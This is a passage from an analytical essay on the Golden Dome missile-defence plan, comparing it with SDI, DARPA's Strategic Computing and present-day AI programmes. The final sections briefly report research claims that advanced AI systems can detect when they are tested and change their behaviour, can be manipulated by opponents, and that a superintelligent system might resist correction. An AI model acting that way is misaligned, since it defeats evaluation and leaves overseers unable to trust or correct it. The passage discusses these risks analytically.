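The cheapest case assumes a very cheap interceptor, a rocket not yet in regular service and an optimistic formula, yet the attacker still spends only a twentieth as much as the defender. The table also leaves out the cost of replacing the satellites every five years. A modern missile may cost several times as much as a Minuteman, but it would have to cost about $400 million for the defence to break even. Cheap launch has therefore made a limited defence more affordable, but the defence still costs more than the missiles needed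 to overcome it.

This matters less against North Korea, because the United States can afford to spend 20 or even 50 times as much as a far poorer opponent. The table also assumes that the attacker fires the extra missile with the others and from the same area. Missiles launched far apart would face different parts of the fleet, and the American Physical Society calculates that new interceptors move into place about every 200 seconds. But a large country can easily fire its missiles together. China's densest silo field, near Hami, has 110 silos within about 25 kilometres of its centre.

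The attacker controls how long the boost phase lasts, however cheap launch becomes. Richard Garwin estimated in 1990 that a solid-fuelled missile could burn out in 100 seconds if it was 5% heavier. If China's missiles did so, the defence would need about 130,000 interceptors instead of 27,000, according to Lair and colleagues' formula. An attacker can also give each warhead its own small engine, so that a hit after the main rocket burns out stops only one warhead. Russia tested this arrangement in 2017.

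Griffin has suggested avoiding the time limit by attacking warheads in midcourse from orbit (Sherman, *Griffin*, Inside Defense, 2025). This would take far fewer interceptors. An interceptor with ten minutes to fly at four kilometres a second can travel 2,400 kilometres, so the defender needs only about 30 in orbit for each one within reach. But by midcourse the missile has released its decoys.

Golden Dome's satellites would be as vulnerable to attack as those planned in the 1980s. A 1990 study at Livermore found that an attacker could destroy undefended Pebbles with small ground-launched rockets for about a fortieth of what the Pebbles cost. Lair and colleagues note that the anti-satellite weapons Russia and China have since tested are probably much more expensive than the study assumed, so the attacker's cost advantage may now be smaller. Both countries also have lasers that can dazzle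 satellites. American officials say Russia is working on an orbital nuclear weapon, which could damage much of a fleet at once. In February 2026 North Korea's ruling party announced that it would develop "special assets for attacking adversary satellites".

American officials sometimes blur the difference between weapons that attack satellites and weapons that stop missiles. General Chance Saltzman, the head of the Space Force, said in February 2026 that "our adversaries have already put interceptors in space". When TWZ asked what he meant, a spokesperson listed anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground or from aircraft, and a Chinese satellite with a grappling arm. All of these can be used against satellites, but none could stop an ICBM. They could threaten American satellites, including any interceptors the United States puts in orbit.

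### Prizes, tests and money

The Space Force is trying a new way of buying the interceptors, through a competition with four milestones and prizes for the teams that reach them, instead of choosing one design and paying for its development. By April 2026 it had made agreements worth up to $3.2 billion with 12 companies, including Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and the newer firm Anduril. Contracts to build a full fleet would come later, if Guetlein's office decides that the interceptors are feasible.

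On 11 August Guetlein announced that all 12 had passed the first milestone, a set of ground tests. Bloomberg, as cited by the Arms Control Association, reported that the tests involved passing data from sensors to interceptors and running spacecraft propulsion systems, and that the companies did not all have to demonstrate the same things. Guetlein said that at this stage the companies were settling the design and testing components.

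Flight tests are due to begin in 2027. To pass the second milestone, a team must launch an interceptor to a chosen point in space. Each team that succeeds will receive $126 million, and the first will get an extra $40 million. If all 12 succeed, these payments will use almost half of the prize money.

Prizes should help the Space Force avoid repeating the early deployment of the ground-based interceptors. They also make it harder to redefine a failure as a partial success, because the Space Force has to set the payment conditions in advance. But reaching an empty point in space is much easier than hitting a rocket that is still accelerating, and the Army's ground-launched Homing Overlay interceptor had already hit a mock warhead in 1984.

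Harrison told Scientific American (*The Pentagon wants thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*) that the awards may improve the technology but do not address the hardest part, building thousands of interceptors and making them work as one system. The administration wants to demonstrate orbiting interceptors as part of Golden Dome by 2028, a presidential election year. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which studies space security, expects the administration to "test something just to be able to say we checked that box".

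Funding has become a more immediate problem. In July 2025 Congress used reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget bills by a simple majority, to provide about $24 billion for missile defence, including $5.6 billion for orbiting interceptors. For 2027 the Pentagon asked for $17.1 billion through reconciliation and only $398 million through the ordinary budget. Guetlein warned in August that disagreement over funding was putting the programme at risk. On 15 September John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, indicated that the Pentagon was unlikely to get the reconciliation money.

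In November the Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee proposed a total of about $9.8 billion, 44% less than the Pentagon had requested. According to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026), the committee supported Golden Dome but said that relying on one-time money "threatens the success" of a long-term programme. Marcia Holmes, the programme's deputy director, said that the 2026 money was already under contract and that the plan for 2028 was on track.

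The committee also noticed the difference between CBO's $1.2 trillion and the figures it had received from the programme. Its draft bill would require an independent cost estimate within 90 days of becoming law.

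## Comparisons between SDI and artificial intelligence programmes

General Guetlein has said that large savings on Golden Dome would depend partly on artificial intelligence (AI). The Pentagon had similar hopes for AI in 1983, when it began a ten-year programme called Strategic Computing a few months after Reagan's speech. The programme's history overlaps with SDI's, and some writers now cite it as a warning about exaggerated claims for AI.

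### Strategic Computing

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $1 billion on Strategic Computing between 1983 and 1993, on top of its normal computing research. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, describe a disagreement between the two men who started the programme. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office and had helped design the forerunner of the internet, wanted to improve chips, computers and AI software together, and expected military uses to follow. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, thought Congress would pay only for specific products with deadlines. The October 1983 plan therefore promised one product to each of three armed services.

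| Product | Promise in 1983 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Land Vehicle, for the Army | Drive 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 km/h, scout a target and report back | Averaged 14 km/h in a demonstration in November 1987 and avoided plastic bins in the road at up to 8 km/h; cancelled in April 1988 |
| Pilot's Associate, for the Air Force | Monitor the aircraft, plan the mission and advise the pilot on tactics | Some useful components; cancelled before it became a complete assistant |
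| Battle management, for the Navy | Work out the enemy's strength, suggest strikes, simulate them and draft the orders | Two planning programs in regular use at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters by the late 1980s |

The plan's land vehicle required technology far beyond what existed. To interpret its camera images, it needed a computer that could carry out 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, at least 250 times as many as existing machines could. It also needed an expert system, a program that applies rules collected from human specialists. The planners wanted this system to have about 6,500 rules and run 7,000 rules a second, while existing systems ran 50 to 100.

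Cooper had expected the vehicle to draw new technology out of the laboratories, but Martin Marietta, the contractor, had to pass a public demonstration every year or so and could not risk untried equipment from DARPA's other projects. Shadows, mud on the road and low autumn sun on the tarmac also disrupted the vehicle's vision. Carnegie Mellon University, which had a smaller research vehicle and no schedule of demonstrations to meet, continued its work after the cancellation, and one of its later vehicles reached 62 miles an hour on a motorway.

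Other parts of the programme did well. By 1989 a speech-recognition system could understand a thousand words from any speaker with 94% accuracy, and research in this area met or exceeded the goals set in 1983. DARPA also paid for some of the first successful computers with thousands of processors working in parallel. In 1990 the military used a planning program called DART to move an army corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf. *ARPA and SCI*, an online review of Roland and Shiman's book, cites a claim by Victor Reis that DART repaid DARPA's 30 years of spending on AI within months. Reis is a former DARPA director, so he is not an independent source.

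Computer vision and expert systems were the greatest disappointments of DARPA's Strategic Computing programme. Fast computers became available, but the expert systems could not use them because large sets of rules became impossible to manage. By about 1990 DARPA had quietly shifted the programme to fast computing for science and engineering, and Congress never asked it to explain what had happened to the work on intelligent machines.

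Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing failed because its managers never connected the parts. *ARPA and SCI* puts more weight on the technology, which no manager could have made ready. John Alic, in his review *Computer technology* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003), argues that it would be misleading to call the programme a failure, since there are few ways to measure one with so many aims. Alic is right about the research as a whole, but Cooper had promoted the programme on the basis of three products, and only the Navy's went into regular use.

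### The connection with SDI

According to Roland and Shiman, Cooper gave SDI its name, though he did not believe it would work. He "dumped" as much of DARPA's missile-defence research as he could on the new SDIO, giving up $400 million and a project on radiation-resistant chips to get rid of it.

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group formed out of concern about computers in nuclear weapons, campaigned against both programmes. Many people suspected a closer connection between the two, and some critics thought Strategic Computing was secretly paying for SDI. Roland and Shiman found no evidence of this. If anything, SDI cost Strategic Computing money. When a deficit-reduction law forced spending cuts in the mid-1980s, Reagan protected SDI, and programmes such as Strategic Computing had to absorb more of the cuts.

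*ARPA and SCI* suggests that DARPA chose the name Strategic Computing to benefit from SDI's name. The dates make this doubtful, because DARPA already had a draft plan called "Strategic Computing and Survivability" in July 1983, about six months before Reagan signed the directive that started SDI.

### Parnas on artificial intelligence

Parnas resigned from SDIO's software panel in 1985, while DARPA was still signing its first Strategic Computing contracts. In one of his eight essays, he explained why AI would not make the SDI software reliable. He first distinguished between AI as any use of computers to solve problems that previously required human intelligence and AI as the technique of expert systems, in which programmers ask specialists for their rules of thumb and write them into a program.

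Parnas admired some of the work that fitted the broader meaning of artificial intelligence, but he could not find a common method in it. Each good program came from a close study of one problem, so it offered little help with the next. He considered expert systems dangerous because the rules that people gave were inconsistent and incomplete. Programmers added another rule whenever the program failed, until nobody could predict what it would do. Supporters always cited the same success, a program that chose components for VAX computers, but Parnas had read that this program had become "a maintenance nightmare". Missile defence also had no human experts at telling warheads from decoys, so programmers had no rules to copy.

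He was right about expert systems. Frederick Hayes-Roth, a leading specialist in them, wrote in 1993 that the current generation had "no hope of producing a robust and general human-like intelligence".

Parnas's view that AI had no general method now looks wrong. Modern AI relies on deep learning, in which a program adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers until it gives good answers to a large set of examples. The same basic approach works for recognising images, translating languages and driving cars. It also improves with more data and faster computers, as *ARPA and SCI* points out, whereas expert systems did not. In the 1980s, computers were thousands of times too slow for it, and the collections of examples were thousands of times too small. Parnas could hardly have known this when he treated a limit of the programs of his day as a limit of the field.

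His doubts about automatic programming have held up even worse. AI systems now write long programs from instructions in ordinary English. In an October 2026 securities filing reported by Infobae, the AI company Anthropic said its model Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

Parnas's complaint about trust is still valid. Engineers also develop deep-learning systems largely by trial and error, and the finished program has no rules in the ordinary sense for them to read. Learning from examples removes the need for a human expert on decoys, but it requires examples of the decoys, which an enemy will try to withhold.

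### Three current arguments

Writers who compare today's AI with Cold War programmes usually choose a case other than SDI. Ciocca, Horowitz and Kahn (2021) open *The Perils of Overhyping Artificial Intelligence* with Strategic Computing. (This is Lauren Kahn, not the Robert Kahn who planned the programme.) They write that it "failed hard in the eyes of the Pentagon" and brought on an AI winter, a period when funders avoided the field. They want military AI to succeed, and worry that exaggerated promises followed by ordinary setbacks could make the United States abandon useful research again.

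The history only partly supports these comparisons. Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, cut AI funding, but his successor restored it. Most computer scientists had welcomed money from the Strategic Computing programme in 1983 while doubting its claims. Frederick Brooks, though optimistic about SDI's software, was among the programme's sharper critics. He thought its plan favoured "the glamorous and speculative" over work that could be done.

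In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025) is much more hostile to current claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can match people at most mental work. Lindsay, a scholar of security and technology at Georgia Tech, does not mention SDI, but he argues that AI companies, defence contractors and Pentagon offices all gain from exaggerating how close AGI is. He puts the chance of AGI by 2027 or 2030 at "approximately zero".

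Motives are a reason to check a claim, but they cannot show that it is false. Lindsay bases that estimate on the argument that computers do not care about anything and so cannot exercise judgement. Even if he is right about judgement, computers may still do most of the work that people are paid for.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) draws its comparisons from the nuclear arms race. It argues that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would be dangerous because the United States might lose, the race might cause a war, or both countries might lose control of the AI they built. It also discusses proposals to put advanced AI under international control, modelled on the plans for atomic energy after 1945.

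Some analysts fear that a very advanced AI system could design a leakproof missile defence that would neutralise a rival's nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures would defeat such a defence, much as physicists argued about SDI.

Ciocca and colleagues examine Strategic Computing, and Rendall and colleagues examine the atomic bomb. Comparing SDI itself with modern AI is therefore an inference from the two records, not an argument taken from either work. Four features of SDI are worth looking for in modern AI programmes: a goal too vague for failure to be established, funding justified by a race, evidence that came mainly from insiders, and rivals who reacted before the weapon existed.

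### Goals, races and insiders

When protecting cities looked impossible, SDI's supporters could say the aim was to strengthen deterrence instead. The goal of AGI can change in a similar way. Lindsay lists definitions that range from doing economically useful mental work to becoming a new form of superhuman life. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 2,778 experts estimated a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, while a few writers maintain that AGI already exists. With so little agreement, nobody can prove a company wrong if it announces success or asks for another ten years.

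Strategic Computing had both open-ended and testable goals. Robert Kahn's goal was "a broad base of machine intelligence technology", which almost any result would have advanced. Cooper's was a vehicle that could drive 50 kilometres across country, which could be tested directly. Most AI products today are closer to the vehicle, because a customer who buys a program to write software or answer letters soon finds out whether it can.

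The closest parallel between SDI and the AI programmes is the argument that the United States was in a race with a rival. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation, a national programme to build intelligent computers. Edward Feigenbaum, an AI researcher whom DARPA had long funded, warned Congress that Japan might take over the field. When Cooper asked for $50 million to start Strategic Computing, a senior congressional aide urged him to spend substantially more. Cooper and Kahn had been to Japan and thought the Japanese were far behind, but Cooper used the threat anyway and later admitted, "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies". Some of SDI's supporters had likewise cited claims about Soviet beam weapons that intelligence reviewers had already judged greatly exaggerated.

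President Trump has said of AI, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds that the claim of such a race is promoted almost entirely by American sources, and they add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. They also note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China, which a government in a desperate race would be unlikely to do. China's AI is a stronger rival than Japan's was, and its best openly available models are only some months behind the American leaders, but it is doubtful that its government is trying to reach superintelligence first.

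Some of the people who might gain most from an AI race have also asked for it to slow down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and Axios reports that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. SDIO, by contrast, regularly asked for more money than Congress would give it. Lindsay explains the AI leaders' appeals less generously, arguing that safety rules make life harder for a large company's smaller competitors, though that may not be their only motive.

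Reliance on evidence from insiders was a serious problem in both programmes of the 1980s. Livermore's managers supplied the estimates for the X-ray laser, and SDIO described its own flight tests. DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's history but withdrew its support before they finished. They got more and better documents from the "garages, attics, and basements" of former employees than from the agency. *ARPA and SCI* repeats their story that DARPA veterans, when asked, could not name a single document from the programme that could be taken at face value.

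AI companies also publish test results for their own products, and they keep some of their strongest systems private, so outsiders know only what the companies choose to share about those systems. But once a company releases a model, anyone can pay a small sum to test it, whereas in 1985 no physicist outside the weapons laboratories could test an X-ray laser.

The Soviet Union approved countermeasures to SDI before the programme had produced a weapon. Rendall and colleagues consider whether a country might go further to stop a rival from reaching superintelligence, by sabotaging or even bombing its data centres. They see reasons to doubt it, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both countries leading in AI have nuclear weapons. The risk would grow if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself.

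The Soviet response to SDI suggests that a less drastic reaction is more likely than war. Moscow prepared decoys, faster rockets and anti-satellite weapons, and it delayed an arms treaty. A government that expected AI to make Golden Dome much better could react the same way long before it knew whether it was right.

### What can be measured

The comparison with SDI fails most clearly on working products, since SDI never put a defence into service and more than a billion people use AI. Researchers can also measure how well AI carries out whole projects. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. The best agent's work was at least as good as a professional's on 2.5% of them. In November 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%.

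Some of SDI's measures also grew quickly, such as the brightness of its directed-energy weapons, but a laser defence needed much more than brightness. The Remote Labor Index counts finished jobs, so a rise in the score is direct evidence of more useful work. The index is still limited, since freelance projects leave out much of what employees do, and an agent that scores 41.3% falls short on almost six projects in ten.

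The research group Epoch AI tested that gap on tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), it reported that none of six recent models met its standard for staff on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher. The models tended to settle for their first attempt, reuse existing ideas and miss the most important findings. However, two Claude models matched a hired contractor at analysing a data centre.

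The two results are compatible, because a model can produce many acceptable freelance projects and still do research less well than a good researcher. Together, the results describe a technology that is improving quickly and is already useful but still has clear faults. No comparable account of SDI was possible, because the programme never produced a finished system to give to a customer.

SDI and AI also faced different kinds of obstacles. In the 1980s AI lacked data and computing power, both of which later became cheap. The land vehicle's later history shows the effect. According to *ARPA and SCI*, the university research behind it led to DARPA's races for driverless cars, which led to the driverless taxis now on American streets. SDI faced an opponent who could change his missiles to defeat it, a problem that driverless cars do not have. Its satellites were also subject to the absentee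 ratio, which more computing power cannot reduce.

One danger that Rendall and colleagues describe is that a superintelligent system could pursue aims of its own and resist people who tried to correct it. SDI had no counterpart to this danger, since a missile defence that failed would have let warheads through. Its history therefore offers little evidence about that risk, for or against.

### Ability and assurance

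Benchmarks measure what a system can do under conditions that researchers can reproduce. Parnas's main objection to SDI concerned assurance, the grounds for believing that software would work the first time in a war that nobody could rehearse. An AI system could perform far better than any program of 1985 without resolving that objection.

Golden Dome's orbiting interceptors may have to fire before a person has time to decide. This time limit is a strong argument for autonomous battle management, in which computers choose the targets and fire without waiting for an order.

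Senators Paul Tsongas and Joseph Biden raised the same difficulty at a hearing in the 1980s. They asked Cooper whether a president could realistically learn of a Soviet attack and make a decision before the missiles' boost phase ended. Cooper dismissed the question as hypothetical and accused Biden of turning the hearing into a carnival. Biden told him that he did not want SDI "in the hands of a man like you".

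The table applies the six features that worried Parnas to a battle-management system built with modern AI. The entries are judgements, since no such system has been publicly tested.

| Feature of the task | How AI could help | What would still be uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown targets | Finds small differences between objects in large amounts of sensor data | Whether training examples resemble the enemy's real decoys |
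| Damage during the battle | Reassigns targets quickly when satellites fail | How it behaves under damage that nobody simulated |
| No realistic test | Invents many more simulated attacks than people could | Whether any of them resembles the real attack |
| No time for repairs | Might find and correct some faults within seconds | Whether a correction that nobody has tested makes things worse |
| Hard deadlines | Gives fast approximate answers | How many objects the enemy launches |
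| Size and constant change | Writes and checks code much faster | Whether tests keep up with the changes |

AI helps most with the size of the software, which was the feature that alarmed the public, and least with what the enemy keeps secret. Golden Dome's current priority also makes its task easier than SDI's, because a few missiles from North Korea, or a small strike on Washington, would put much less load on the computers than 3,000 Soviet missiles. But even a small attacker can use decoys that the defender has never seen.

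Deep learning may add another weakness. Rendall and colleagues cite extensive evidence that clever opponents can manipulate the most advanced AI systems. A decoy would need to resemble a warhead only in the features that the defender's program had learned to detect, though possibly neither the decoy's designer nor the programmers would know which features those were.

They also report that the most advanced systems can often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes change their behaviour when they do. The Heritage Foundation's point that a program cannot tell a simulated attack from a real one still holds for a narrow program that only sorts warheads from decoys, but it is less safe to assume this of a general-purpose AI system in charge of the whole battle.

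The Navy's part of Strategic Computing shows how people can come to trust such software. DARPA installed the planning programs in a room near the Pacific Fleet's headquarters and fed them the same data that the staff received, but kept their mistakes from affecting real operations. Officers used the programs every day and reported faults, which the programmers corrected. Parts of Golden Dome could follow this example. Its satellites will observe real rocket launches every week, so engineers can learn how reliably the software detects and tracks them. These launches will not show how well the software chooses what to shoot at in a real attack with decoys.

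In July 2023, OpenAI took on a related problem of assurance in a post called *Introducing Superalignment*. Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The company gave a new team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, four years and a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence. With a deadline of July 2027, this was a much more definite promise than Reagan's. OpenAI added that a solution would have to include evidence good enough to convince other researchers, which is close to Parnas's demand that people know how good the software is. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and the company broke up the team more than three years before the deadline.

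Unlike SDI's programmers, alignment researchers can study systems that millions of people already use and correct them when something goes wrong. To align a superintelligent system, they would have to rely on what they had learned from weaker ones, some of which behave differently when tested. Rendall and colleagues believe that people could stop a badly aligned system only before it became superintelligent. If so, the first serious failure of a superintelligent system would leave as little time for repairs as a missile attack.
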